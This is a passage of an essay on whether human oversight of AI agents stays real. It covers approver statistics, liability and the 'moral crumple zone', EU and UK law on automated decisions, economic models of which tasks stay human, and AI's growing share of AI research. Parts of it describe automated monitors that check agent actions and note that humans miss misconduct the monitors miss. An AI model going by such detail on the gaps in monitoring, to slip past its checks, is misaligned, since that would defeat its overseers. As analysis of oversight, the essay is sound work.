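| Fairly good machine, careful approver | 200 | 180 | 120 | 20 |
| Poor machine, inattentive approver | 1,000 | 30 | 270 | 970 |
| Excellent machine, inattentive approver | 10 | 0 | 300 | 10 |

The inattentive approvers reject about 3% of actions more or less at random. Inattentive approval of an excellent machine does less harm than careful review of a fairly good one, so it can look safe for years. But if an update makes the excellent machine as bad as the poor one, its approver will still let nearly everything through, so her approval rate won't change.

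A higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean worse oversight. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the rest are fine, a perfect approver would approve 99.9%. Claude Code's users reject more than 0.1% of actions, perhaps because they also refuse harmless ones that aren't what they wanted.

To tell these cases apart, a firm needs at least two other measurements. The first is the share of planted errors the approver catches, which Anthropic's experiment measured. It would be about 90% for the careful approver and 3% for the other two. The second is an independent check of a random sample of approved actions by someone with more time and no stake in the result. In a sample of 500, that person would expect to find about 50 harmful actions from the poor machine, but only one or none in each of the other cases.

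Review times can reveal some approvals given without proper review. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim hasn't read the file, though one who spends five minutes may not have read it either. A firm can also check whether rejections rise when the proposals get worse, for instance after a faulty update or when the agents start work in an unfamiliar area. An approver whose rejection rate stays at 3% throughout probably isn't responding to the quality of the proposals.

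For decisions about people, successful appeals can reveal mistakes that the approver missed. But many people don't appeal, and someone killed in an air strike can't. When a decision harms outsiders, the firm or army responsible may have to look for errors that nobody will report.

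## Whether law and liability can keep the human role real

Law can give a firm a reason to look for errors that nobody would otherwise report, by making the firm pay for the harm or by requiring a competent person to review its decisions. An AI system can't pay damages or go to prison, so a person or a company has to answer for what it does. Some people find this reassuring because they think nobody sensible would accept blame for decisions they couldn't influence, so whoever answers for AI will insist on real authority over it.

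Legal liability does not necessarily keep the human role real. A company can pay for harm out of its own funds or insurance even if no employee checked the decision. People also accept responsibility without authority, often because they need the job.

### How liability could pay for careful review

Courts in many countries ask whether a defendant took reasonable care. Under a well-known formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose one in 1,000 of the chilled-food firm's orders would cause £20,000 of harm to outsiders, an average of £20 per order, and a careful check costs £5. If the approver catches half of the harmful orders, her checks prevent £10 of harm per order, and the firm would be negligent to skip them. If she catches only a tenth, they prevent £2 per order,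 and the firm could argue that reasonable care doesn't require them.

Negligence law therefore favours human review only where review works. Under strict liability, the firm pays for harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to find the cheapest safeguard, which need not be a person. If an AI classifier costs 10p an order and stops 80% of the harm, only £4 of harm per order remains, so even a perfect human approver would cost more than she saved. Outsiders would be safer than before, but the firm would have no financial reason to keep her.

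Making the approver personally liable might not help much either. She gains nothing when a good order goes through and could lose her savings when a bad one does, so she has a strong reason to refuse anything doubtful. Holding the answerable officer liable makes more sense, because he can hire more reviewers or lower the spending limit. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify company accounts personally, and knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Executives still rely on what their staff tell them, but they can order better checks, which an approver working through a queue usually can't.

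### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who had limited control over an automated system can still absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The woman was walking her bicycle across the road, and Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber's system calculated 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. To avoid erratic driving, Uber had also disabled its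 own software's emergency braking. It relied on a safety driver to step in but had not designed the system to alert her.

Within days, video from inside the car showed the driver glancing down until just before the collision, and news coverage began to focus on her. The police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but raised the possibility of seeking charges against the driver. Police later said she had been streaming a television show.

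Elish wrote before the case was over. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In its final report, the Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency.

The driver was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly, removed the safeguards that might have made up for it, and escaped prosecution. A firm that expects the same outcome has less reason to improve its approver's working conditions, and may value the approver more for taking the blame than for catching errors.

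Rules can build in this kind of blame. American aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this. Elish explains that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had mostly monitored automated aircraft had to fly by hand amid confusing alarms. All 228 people on board died. The autopilot had behaved as certified, so under that standard only the crew could have failed. A law on AI agents would repeat the mistake if it counted an agent as safe whenever a person had the chance to reject its actions.

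Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer, and that the operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had no way of knowing, and the manufacturer was blamed. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had found the fault. This suggests that good records and a slow investigation can protect the operator, but Elish studies a handful of accidents and how the public saw them, not how courts usually divide liability.

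### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Some laws regulate the review itself. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In many cases, Article 22 therefore provides human review only after the decision, and only to people who know to ask for it.

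Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automation, there is an obvious incentive to add a human signature. European data protection authorities tried to close that loophole in guidelines finalised in 2018, which say that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. British guidance similarly warns against rubber-stamping. A doctor who denies an insurance claim in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's reportedly did, would find it very hard to meet this standard.

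The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a harder version of the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and withheld the factors and their weights. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to act, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

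The EU court found that producing a credit score could itself be a decision covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include producing a score, and nobody disputed that a computer produced it. To establish the effect, they relied on a finding, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that a low score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

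The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court therefore held that scoring is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract (ruling reproduced by Michalsons). It sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to settle whether German law authorised the practice.

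This means that firms may not satisfy the law by putting a person at the end of the process, since the score counted as the decision even though a banker was involved. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner extended the point to AI the same day, noting that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for a decision.

But the court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". How often a bank follows low scores can't show whether it draws strongly on them, just as an approval rate can't show whether an approver is careful. A bank could even have staff overrule a few scores at random to look more independent. Because Article 22 protects individuals, it would cover an agent's decision to dismiss the technician but not its decision to buy milk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a firm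 could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

### Article 14 and the delay

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
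- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though some police and border work is exempt.

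This list is fairly good and covers much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. The provision on automation bias is the weakest because, as Skitka's training experiment showed, an overseer can know about the bias and still miss errors the computer fails to detect.

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet, so no one knows how it will work. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, delayed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

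### Britain and California

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 writes the older guidance into law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

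The British Act defines a real reviewer more clearly than Article 22 does, but it requires one in fewer cases. The general restriction on automated decisions now applies mainly to those that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation may automate most other decisions if it tells people it is doing so and lets them comment, contest the decision and ask for human involvement.

California's law of September 2026 concerns firing someone by AI alone. Any ban of this kind depends on what a human must do before the decision no longer counts as the AI's alone. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, set a sensible standard. If an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone, a human reviewer would have had to gather other relevant information, such as the worker's evaluations or examples of their work. An inspector can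 check for this, because a file that contains only the software's output shows that nobody did the review.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) thinks most rules of this kind mistakenly assume that people can oversee algorithms. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of the algorithms that governments use. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and others call for meaningful human input. He argues that all of them make this assumption, whereas the evidence shows that people mostly can't do the overseeing.

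His more original objection is that these policies help flawed systems win acceptance. When critics complain that an algorithm makes mistakes, the agency replies that a person will catch them. It then adopts the algorithm without having to show that the algorithm is good enough or that the person catches mistakes. The policies also create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because the agency and the vendor can blame the person when something goes wrong.

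One of Green's examples is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a computer's estimate of his risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the software worked because its maker kept that secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided they received written warnings about the scores' limitations and did not treat them as decisive. The judge's discretion made the secret formula acceptable. Green also discusses face recognition in Detroit, where police defended the technology by promising that people would review every match. In 2020, after a false match, they arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed.

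Stricter wording wouldn't satisfy Green, because a duty to review meaningfully doesn't give anyone the ability to do it. He would shift the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Once the system was running, the agency would track when staff overrode it.

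The demand for evidence is the best part of the proposal. It would have required Detroit's police to test whether their reviewers rejected false matches before relying on them to do so. Democratic approval is less certain to help. City councillors who must vote within days on a long technical report are in much the same position as the approver with her queue, and may well defer to whoever wrote the report. Private firms like the chilled-food company also have no obvious public body to approve their algorithms, although a regulator could still require the evidence. Green relies on examples to show that policies have legitimised bad systems, because a survey of policies can't show how often this happens.

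### How to repair the duty

Others would keep the human reviewer and make the review harder to fake. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), which draws on a workshop of advocates, officials, and legal and technical experts, proposes "encircling" the AI used in public benefits with human oversight.

De Liban had seen in Arkansas what happens without it. The Verge reported in 2018 that nurses there visited disabled people and filled in an assessment, but an algorithm decided how many hours of home care each person received. It cut one woman with cerebral palsy from 56 hours a week to 32. De Liban, then a legal aid lawyer, sued, and the litigation revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, affecting hundreds of people. A judge ordered the state to stop using it. The nurse who met the patient could see that the result made no sense but had no power to change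 it, so people outside the process had to correct it. Appeals and lawsuits are slow, but they don't depend on the reviewer's attention.

Kasneci and Kasneci warn that oversight remains nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They recommend that reviewers of high-stakes decisions write a justification in their own words, and that the riskiest actions go through an independent check. Writing a justification makes it harder to approve a decision without thinking, unless reviewers have an AI system write it for them.

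A regulator could also set a minimum review time. If a typical file takes six minutes to read, a reviewer can read 80 in an eight-hour day. If she logs 400, she can't have read them all, but she could also log 80 without reading them.

Audits of how often reviewers agree with the machine are easy to run but hard to interpret. It is more informative to change the machine's recommendation and see whether the decision changes with it. Suppose a regulator takes 100 old loan applications and gives each to two reviewers at the same bank. One of the two, chosen at random, sees a recommendation to approve, and the other a recommendation to refuse. The results at two invented banks might look like this:

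| | Approved when the machine recommended approval | Approved when it recommended refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 65 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 10 |
| Bank B | 97 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 93 |

Reviewers at both banks might agree with the machine more than 90% of the time in ordinary work, when it is usually right. But the test shows that Bank A's reviewers mostly decide for themselves and that Bank B's hardly do. It would also give a court evidence for deciding whether a bank "draws strongly" on a score. Reviewers who know they are being tested will read more carefully, so the regulator would need to mix the old files in with new ones and make sure no real applicant received the result.

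When a reviewer overrules the machine, her decision also has to stand. An inspector could check this by looking at what happened after 20 such decisions. If the firm's agents split up and resubmitted half of the orders she had rejected, she has less authority than her job formally gives her.

### What an inspector can check

Authority, time and records are good things to regulate because an inspector can check them without being an expert in the work. The inspector can see whether reversals took effect, how many cases each reviewer handled and whether the firm kept a log of what the agents did. After an accident, investigators may also learn from the log that the approver never received the information she needed. Rules on all three would make it much harder for a firm to use the approver as a moral crumple zone.

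It is harder to check whether an approver understands what she is approving. A qualification shows that she once learned how such systems work, and catching planted errors shows that she can spot mistakes somebody thought of in advance. Neither shows that she understands the plan for 400 shops that an agent sent her this morning. If the plan is beyond her, more time and a clearer right to refuse won't help her understand it, and a duty to give reasons may just teach her to write plausible ones.

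A legislature could go further and ban firms from using a system for any task where their reviewers fail the tests. That would extend Green's demand for evidence to private companies and protect human understanding by limiting the systems to work that somebody can follow. It would also be expensive, as Bainbridge's remedies were. The chilled-food firm might have to plan deliveries one region at a time so that its approver could understand what she was approving, and throw away some milk it could have sold with a better plan.

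## Whether the remaining tasks stay human

A law banning systems that nobody at the firm can understand would reserve some work for people. Without such a law, people keep a task only while machines can't do it or cost too much. The technician's threat to strike and the approver's power to refuse both disappear if the firm no longer needs anyone in their jobs. Economists disagree about how long such jobs could last, mostly because they assume different things will stay scarce.

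### Why machines would take over essential work

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* assumes that some finite amount of computing power (compute) is enough to do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Automating a given task might still cost more than it is worth, but the assumptions cover physical work, since computers can control machines, and even therapy. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never gets tired and knows the patient perfectly, and he doubts that people would insist on a human instead.

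He defines bottleneck work as work that must either expand or become extremely expensive for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work can stay fixed without its price rising very far. He thinks the bottlenecks probably include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics, policing, national security and decision making. Supplementary work probably includes the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and judicial work.

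In the model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one of these tasks, the limited number of people would hold back everything else. Firms would then gain almost nothing from spending extra compute on the other tasks, but a great deal from spending it on this one, so they would eventually automate it, however inefficient machines were at it.

Comparative advantage doesn't prevent machines from taking on the remaining human tasks. When one trading partner is enormous, that partner ends up producing some of everything, although comparative advantage is often taken to mean that people and machines should each specialise. People may go on doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but they are no longer the only ones who can do it.

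### The two-task example with a substitute

In the earlier two-task example, with σ at 0.5, machines did 100 units of one task, people did one unit of the other, and people received 99% of the income. Now suppose that machines can also do the human task, but need 10 units of compute to match one unit of labour. Each unit of their own task takes one unit of compute. Firms divide the compute between the two tasks to get the most output.

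One unit of labour now saves 10 units of compute, so an economy with 100 units of compute and one unit of labour produces as much as one with 110 units of compute and no people. People contribute the equivalent of 10 of those 110 units, or about 9%, which is also their share of income.

| Compute | Can machines do the human task? | Total output | People's income | Labour share | Output lost if everyone stops work |
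|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | Yes | 6.35 | 0.58 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | Yes | 58.3 | 0.58 | 1% | 1% |

About three quarters of all income still goes to the human task, because it remains the harder one to supply. But with 100 units of compute, machines do 88% of that task. A task can therefore stay a weak link without giving much power to the people who do it.

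The last column matters most for control because it shows how little would be lost if everyone went on strike once machines can do the human task. Restrepo makes the same point about half the workforce stopping work: "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

The example also shows why wages stop rising. No firm will pay a worker more than it costs to replace her with compute. If the chilled-food firm could buy equally good checks for £600 a week, it wouldn't keep paying its approver £1,000. Where only people do a supplementary task, they earn less than the replacement cost, which is why firms haven't automated it. Output grows with compute while wages stay under this cap, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

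Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before automation, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI firms for scarce land and energy. Even if people could move to such a zone, they would have no say over what happened outside it.

How suddenly wages adjust depends on what holds automation back. If machines in the example can do the human task from the start, firms begin using them for it once compute reaches about 3.2 units, and people's income levels off at 0.58. If engineers discover how to automate the task only when compute reaches 100 units, income climbs to 0.98 and then immediately drops to 0.58. In that case, people have the most bargaining power just before the task is automated, and then they lose it.

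### Which kinds of oversight growth could do without

If Restrepo is right, machines will at least share the work of making decisions, and the tasks that stay exclusively human will be ones that growth doesn't depend on. But he presents his lists only as illustrations, and "decision making" covers very different things. The work of approving orders one by one grows with the number of orders, so a growing firm would eventually have to automate it or stop requiring it. The work of choosing the firm's aims might not have to grow at all. A person can decide once which towns to serve, and the firm can then sell ten times as much without a new decision. By Restrepo's own definition, some of the most important oversight could therefore count as supplementary, and an economy could leave it to people at little cost.

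Judicial work also suggests that people who are unnecessary for growth can still have power. A judge who orders the chilled-food firm to stop overcharging relies on the law and on somebody to enforce it, not on the output that would be lost if judges went on strike. However, Restrepo lists policing among the likely bottlenecks, so the judge might be human while the police were machines. Her rulings would then have effect only if the machines carried them out, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues worry about.

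Restrepo's model has no laws that reserve work for people. Such a law would cause large losses if it covered a task that had to expand with output. In the example, keeping machines out of the human task reduces output from 6.35 to 0.99 with 100 units of compute, and from 58.3 to 1.00 with 1,000. A society could decide to accept this loss, but the loss would grow with every new data centre, and so would the pressure to repeal the law.

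### Doubts about the premises

In *Discussion*, their comments on the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that any amount of compute could replace an athlete, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. But they also point out that growth doesn't require machines to replace everyone, only to do some set of tasks that lets output grow indefinitely. This makes the premise easier to satisfy and is worse for workers' bargaining power, since people could do many tasks that machines can't and still not be needed for growth.

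They are less sure that compute will keep growing. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, more compute would cost proportionally more, and firms might find people cheaper for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision can already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

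Restrepo's own figures also suggest a long wait. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Matching eight billion brains would therefore take between 80,000 and 8 million times today's compute. Capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007. At that pace the wait would be roughly 25 to 40 years, which fits Jones and Tonetti's view that some tasks will stay human for decades. This estimate is very rough, though, because an AI system doesn't have to simulate a brain to do a job and might replace most workers with far less compute.

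Even if the premises hold, Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with no automation is a poor guide to what workers would gain from further automation. They also warn that the owners of AI systems could become so much richer than everyone else that they gain overwhelming political power. Workers might then receive less than they add to output, contrary to the model's assumption. One of Restrepo's suggestions is to treat compute as a public resource and share the returns. That would replace lost wages, but it would give people control only if they also had a say in how the compute was used.

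### Upkeep that never ends

In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue that one kind of human work, which they call structured human-data work, is permanent. It includes evaluating and auditing AI output, handling exceptions, and revising the standards for a good answer. This is probably the closest to oversight of all the work that economists expect people to keep.

In their model, this work builds up a stock of AI capability, which decays as the world changes. A software update breaks the old tests, customers start asking for new things, or a law changes what counts as acceptable. Each year's stock depends on the last:

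Next year's capability = (1 − δ) × this year's capability + η × labour spent on upkeep

Here δ is the share of capability lost each year and η is how effective the labour is. In the long run, the share of workers who do this job settles at:

s = γδ / (γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ))

The variable γ measures how much capability raises productivity, α is capital's share of income and r is the discount rate. If γ is 0.05, δ is 15%, α is 0.35 and r is 4%, then 5.7% of workers maintain AI systems. Ansari and colleagues drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered plausible and got an average of 5.85%. They did not estimate the two most important variables, γ and δ, from data, so the result is much less precise than it looks.

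The share is above zero whenever capability decays, but only because the model assumes that only people can repair it. If AI systems repaired nine tenths of each year's decay themselves, the same formula applied to the remaining tenth would give 2% of workers instead of 5.7%. If they repaired all of it, the share would be zero. Restrepo assumes that machines can do this work at some finite cost. The two models differ on upkeep because of these assumptions, and neither tests its own.

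The 5.7% is also a share of workers, not of income. Everyone else in the model still has a job producing goods and services, so we can't infer from it how many people would do this work in an economy where machines did almost everything. The paper mentions "our platform data" on contracts and hourly rates, so its authors may have a commercial interest in demand for such work.

Part of their argument could still hold even if machines did most of the upkeep, because people remain the best authority on changes in what they want. But an AI system could ask them about those changes, as a market researcher does, and answering a survey doesn't give anyone the power to stop the system.

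### Paying for the human touch

People may also keep jobs because customers like having them there, which Susskind calls the preference limit. The economist Adam Ozimek gives good historical evidence for this. The player piano dates from 1895 and restaurants have had tablets for ordering and paying since 2013, yet the United States still has more than 200,000 musicians and composers and 1.9 million waiters. But Ozimek also notes that the musicians who accompanied silent films lost their jobs. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending on the human element to grow as people get richer.

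Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how strong the effect could be, using an invented consumer whose satisfaction is:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose a consumer has an amount K of machine-made goods and an amount L of human performance, such as live music. Machine-made goods can give her up to 10 points of satisfaction and human performance only one, but she values additional machine-made goods less as they become plentiful. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what a little more of each would be worth to her, labour's share of her spending is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

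Forethought nevertheless concludes that the labour share will probably approach zero. Natural beaches and historical artefacts are also scarce, so much of the money could go to them instead. A human concert takes up an evening that the audience could spend on something a machine does better. Most importantly, the example assumes that machines keep making more of the same goods, but companies also invent new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, although nobody else can sell it. Human performers might similarly lose ground to entertainment that doesn't exist yet.

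Predictions about which tasks will stay human depend on guesses about taste, and Forethought admits that people might always prefer to watch other people play football. The answer matters less for oversight, since jobs like these don't involve supervising AI.

Forethought's list of "contest goods" is more worrying. These are things like weapons, hacking and legal services, whose value depends on having more or better than one's opponent. People may get tired of machine-made furniture, but an army facing a well-equipped enemy can always use a better weapon. A country facing such an enemy would struggle to keep a slower human in a job that a machine could do, and these are some of the jobs where a person's refusal matters most.

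### The cost of waiting for a person

When AI speeds up the rest of a job, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, so there is more to gain from dropping it. Suppose a change to a program takes 10 hours to write and two hours to review. Dropping the review would save a sixth of the time. If AI cuts the writing to six minutes, dropping the review would save 95% of the remaining time. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, which says that the more you speed up one part of a process, the more the other parts limit the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has encountered this effect and that human code review is the new constraint.

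The chilled-food firm would compare the cost of its approver with the losses she prevents. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and costs the firm £4,000, and she catches half of them. She saves the firm an average of £2 per action. If her wages come to 10p per action and the delay costs 90p, she is worth keeping. But if better agents take only one harmful action in 5,000, she saves 40p per action and still costs £1. The firm then has a reason to remove her, even though she still catches half of the harmful actions.

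Competition makes the delay more damaging. If a rival's agents buy a cheap load of milk immediately, it will be gone by the time the approver has looked at the order. Each firm that drops its approver puts those that still wait at a greater disadvantage, so they might all give up a safeguard they would all have preferred to keep. A law covering every firm could prevent this within one country, but not between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the cost of mistakes to restrain most firms, but it will restrain them less as the agents improve.

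Firms are more likely to replace the approver with another AI system than to remove the check. Anthropic already does this on a large scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

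Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. People therefore see roughly one transcript in every one or two million. They can give 50 cases a week proper attention, a real advantage over an approver who has 14 seconds for each. They also decide what the monitors should look for, but they won't see misconduct that the monitors miss.

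### How much AI research people still do

AI research is a good place to look for early signs of whether the remaining tasks will stay human, because the companies that build the best AI systems can use them first. Restrepo also finds that maximising an economy's long-run welfare would mean giving science priority for compute early on, since discoveries make all later production more efficient.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AL4's share of the work rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work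 was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

Anthropic measured itself using internal messages and documents, and other companies have no standard method for producing a comparable figure. Business Today notes the added risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The index also does not measure the quality of supervision. A task that a person supervises counts as AL4 whether she studies the result or only glances at it.

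Choosing what to investigate seemed like work that might stay human. Anthropic compared its models with people at picking the next step in research sessions. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Picking the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing which problems matter, and Anthropic still considered judgment about which problems matter a human advantage. But there is no sharp distinction between the two decisions, and the best models went from level with people to clearly ahead on the smaller one in five months.

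An outside assessment followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People remained in control and mainly used AI as a research assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

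Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But if it is even roughly right, a researcher can spend at most a twelfth as long checking each piece of work as she would once have spent producing it. She is still in charge of the work but probably knows much less about it.

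Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions on its own to training models.

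People disagree about how near that point is. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress, and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously finds it plausible that the models of July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment.

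Anthropic has described a future in which AI keeps making research more efficient but people still choose its direction. The Decoder reports that the company sees itself on this path, with firms of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more. Those 100 people would direct far more output than managers do today, with far fewer colleagues to tell them when something was wrong.

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on "deep learning and alignment", as quoted by The Indian Express. The company may well miss that date. But alignment research includes working out how to tell whether an AI system is doing what people want, so meeting the target would mean handing machines part of the work that makes human oversight possible.
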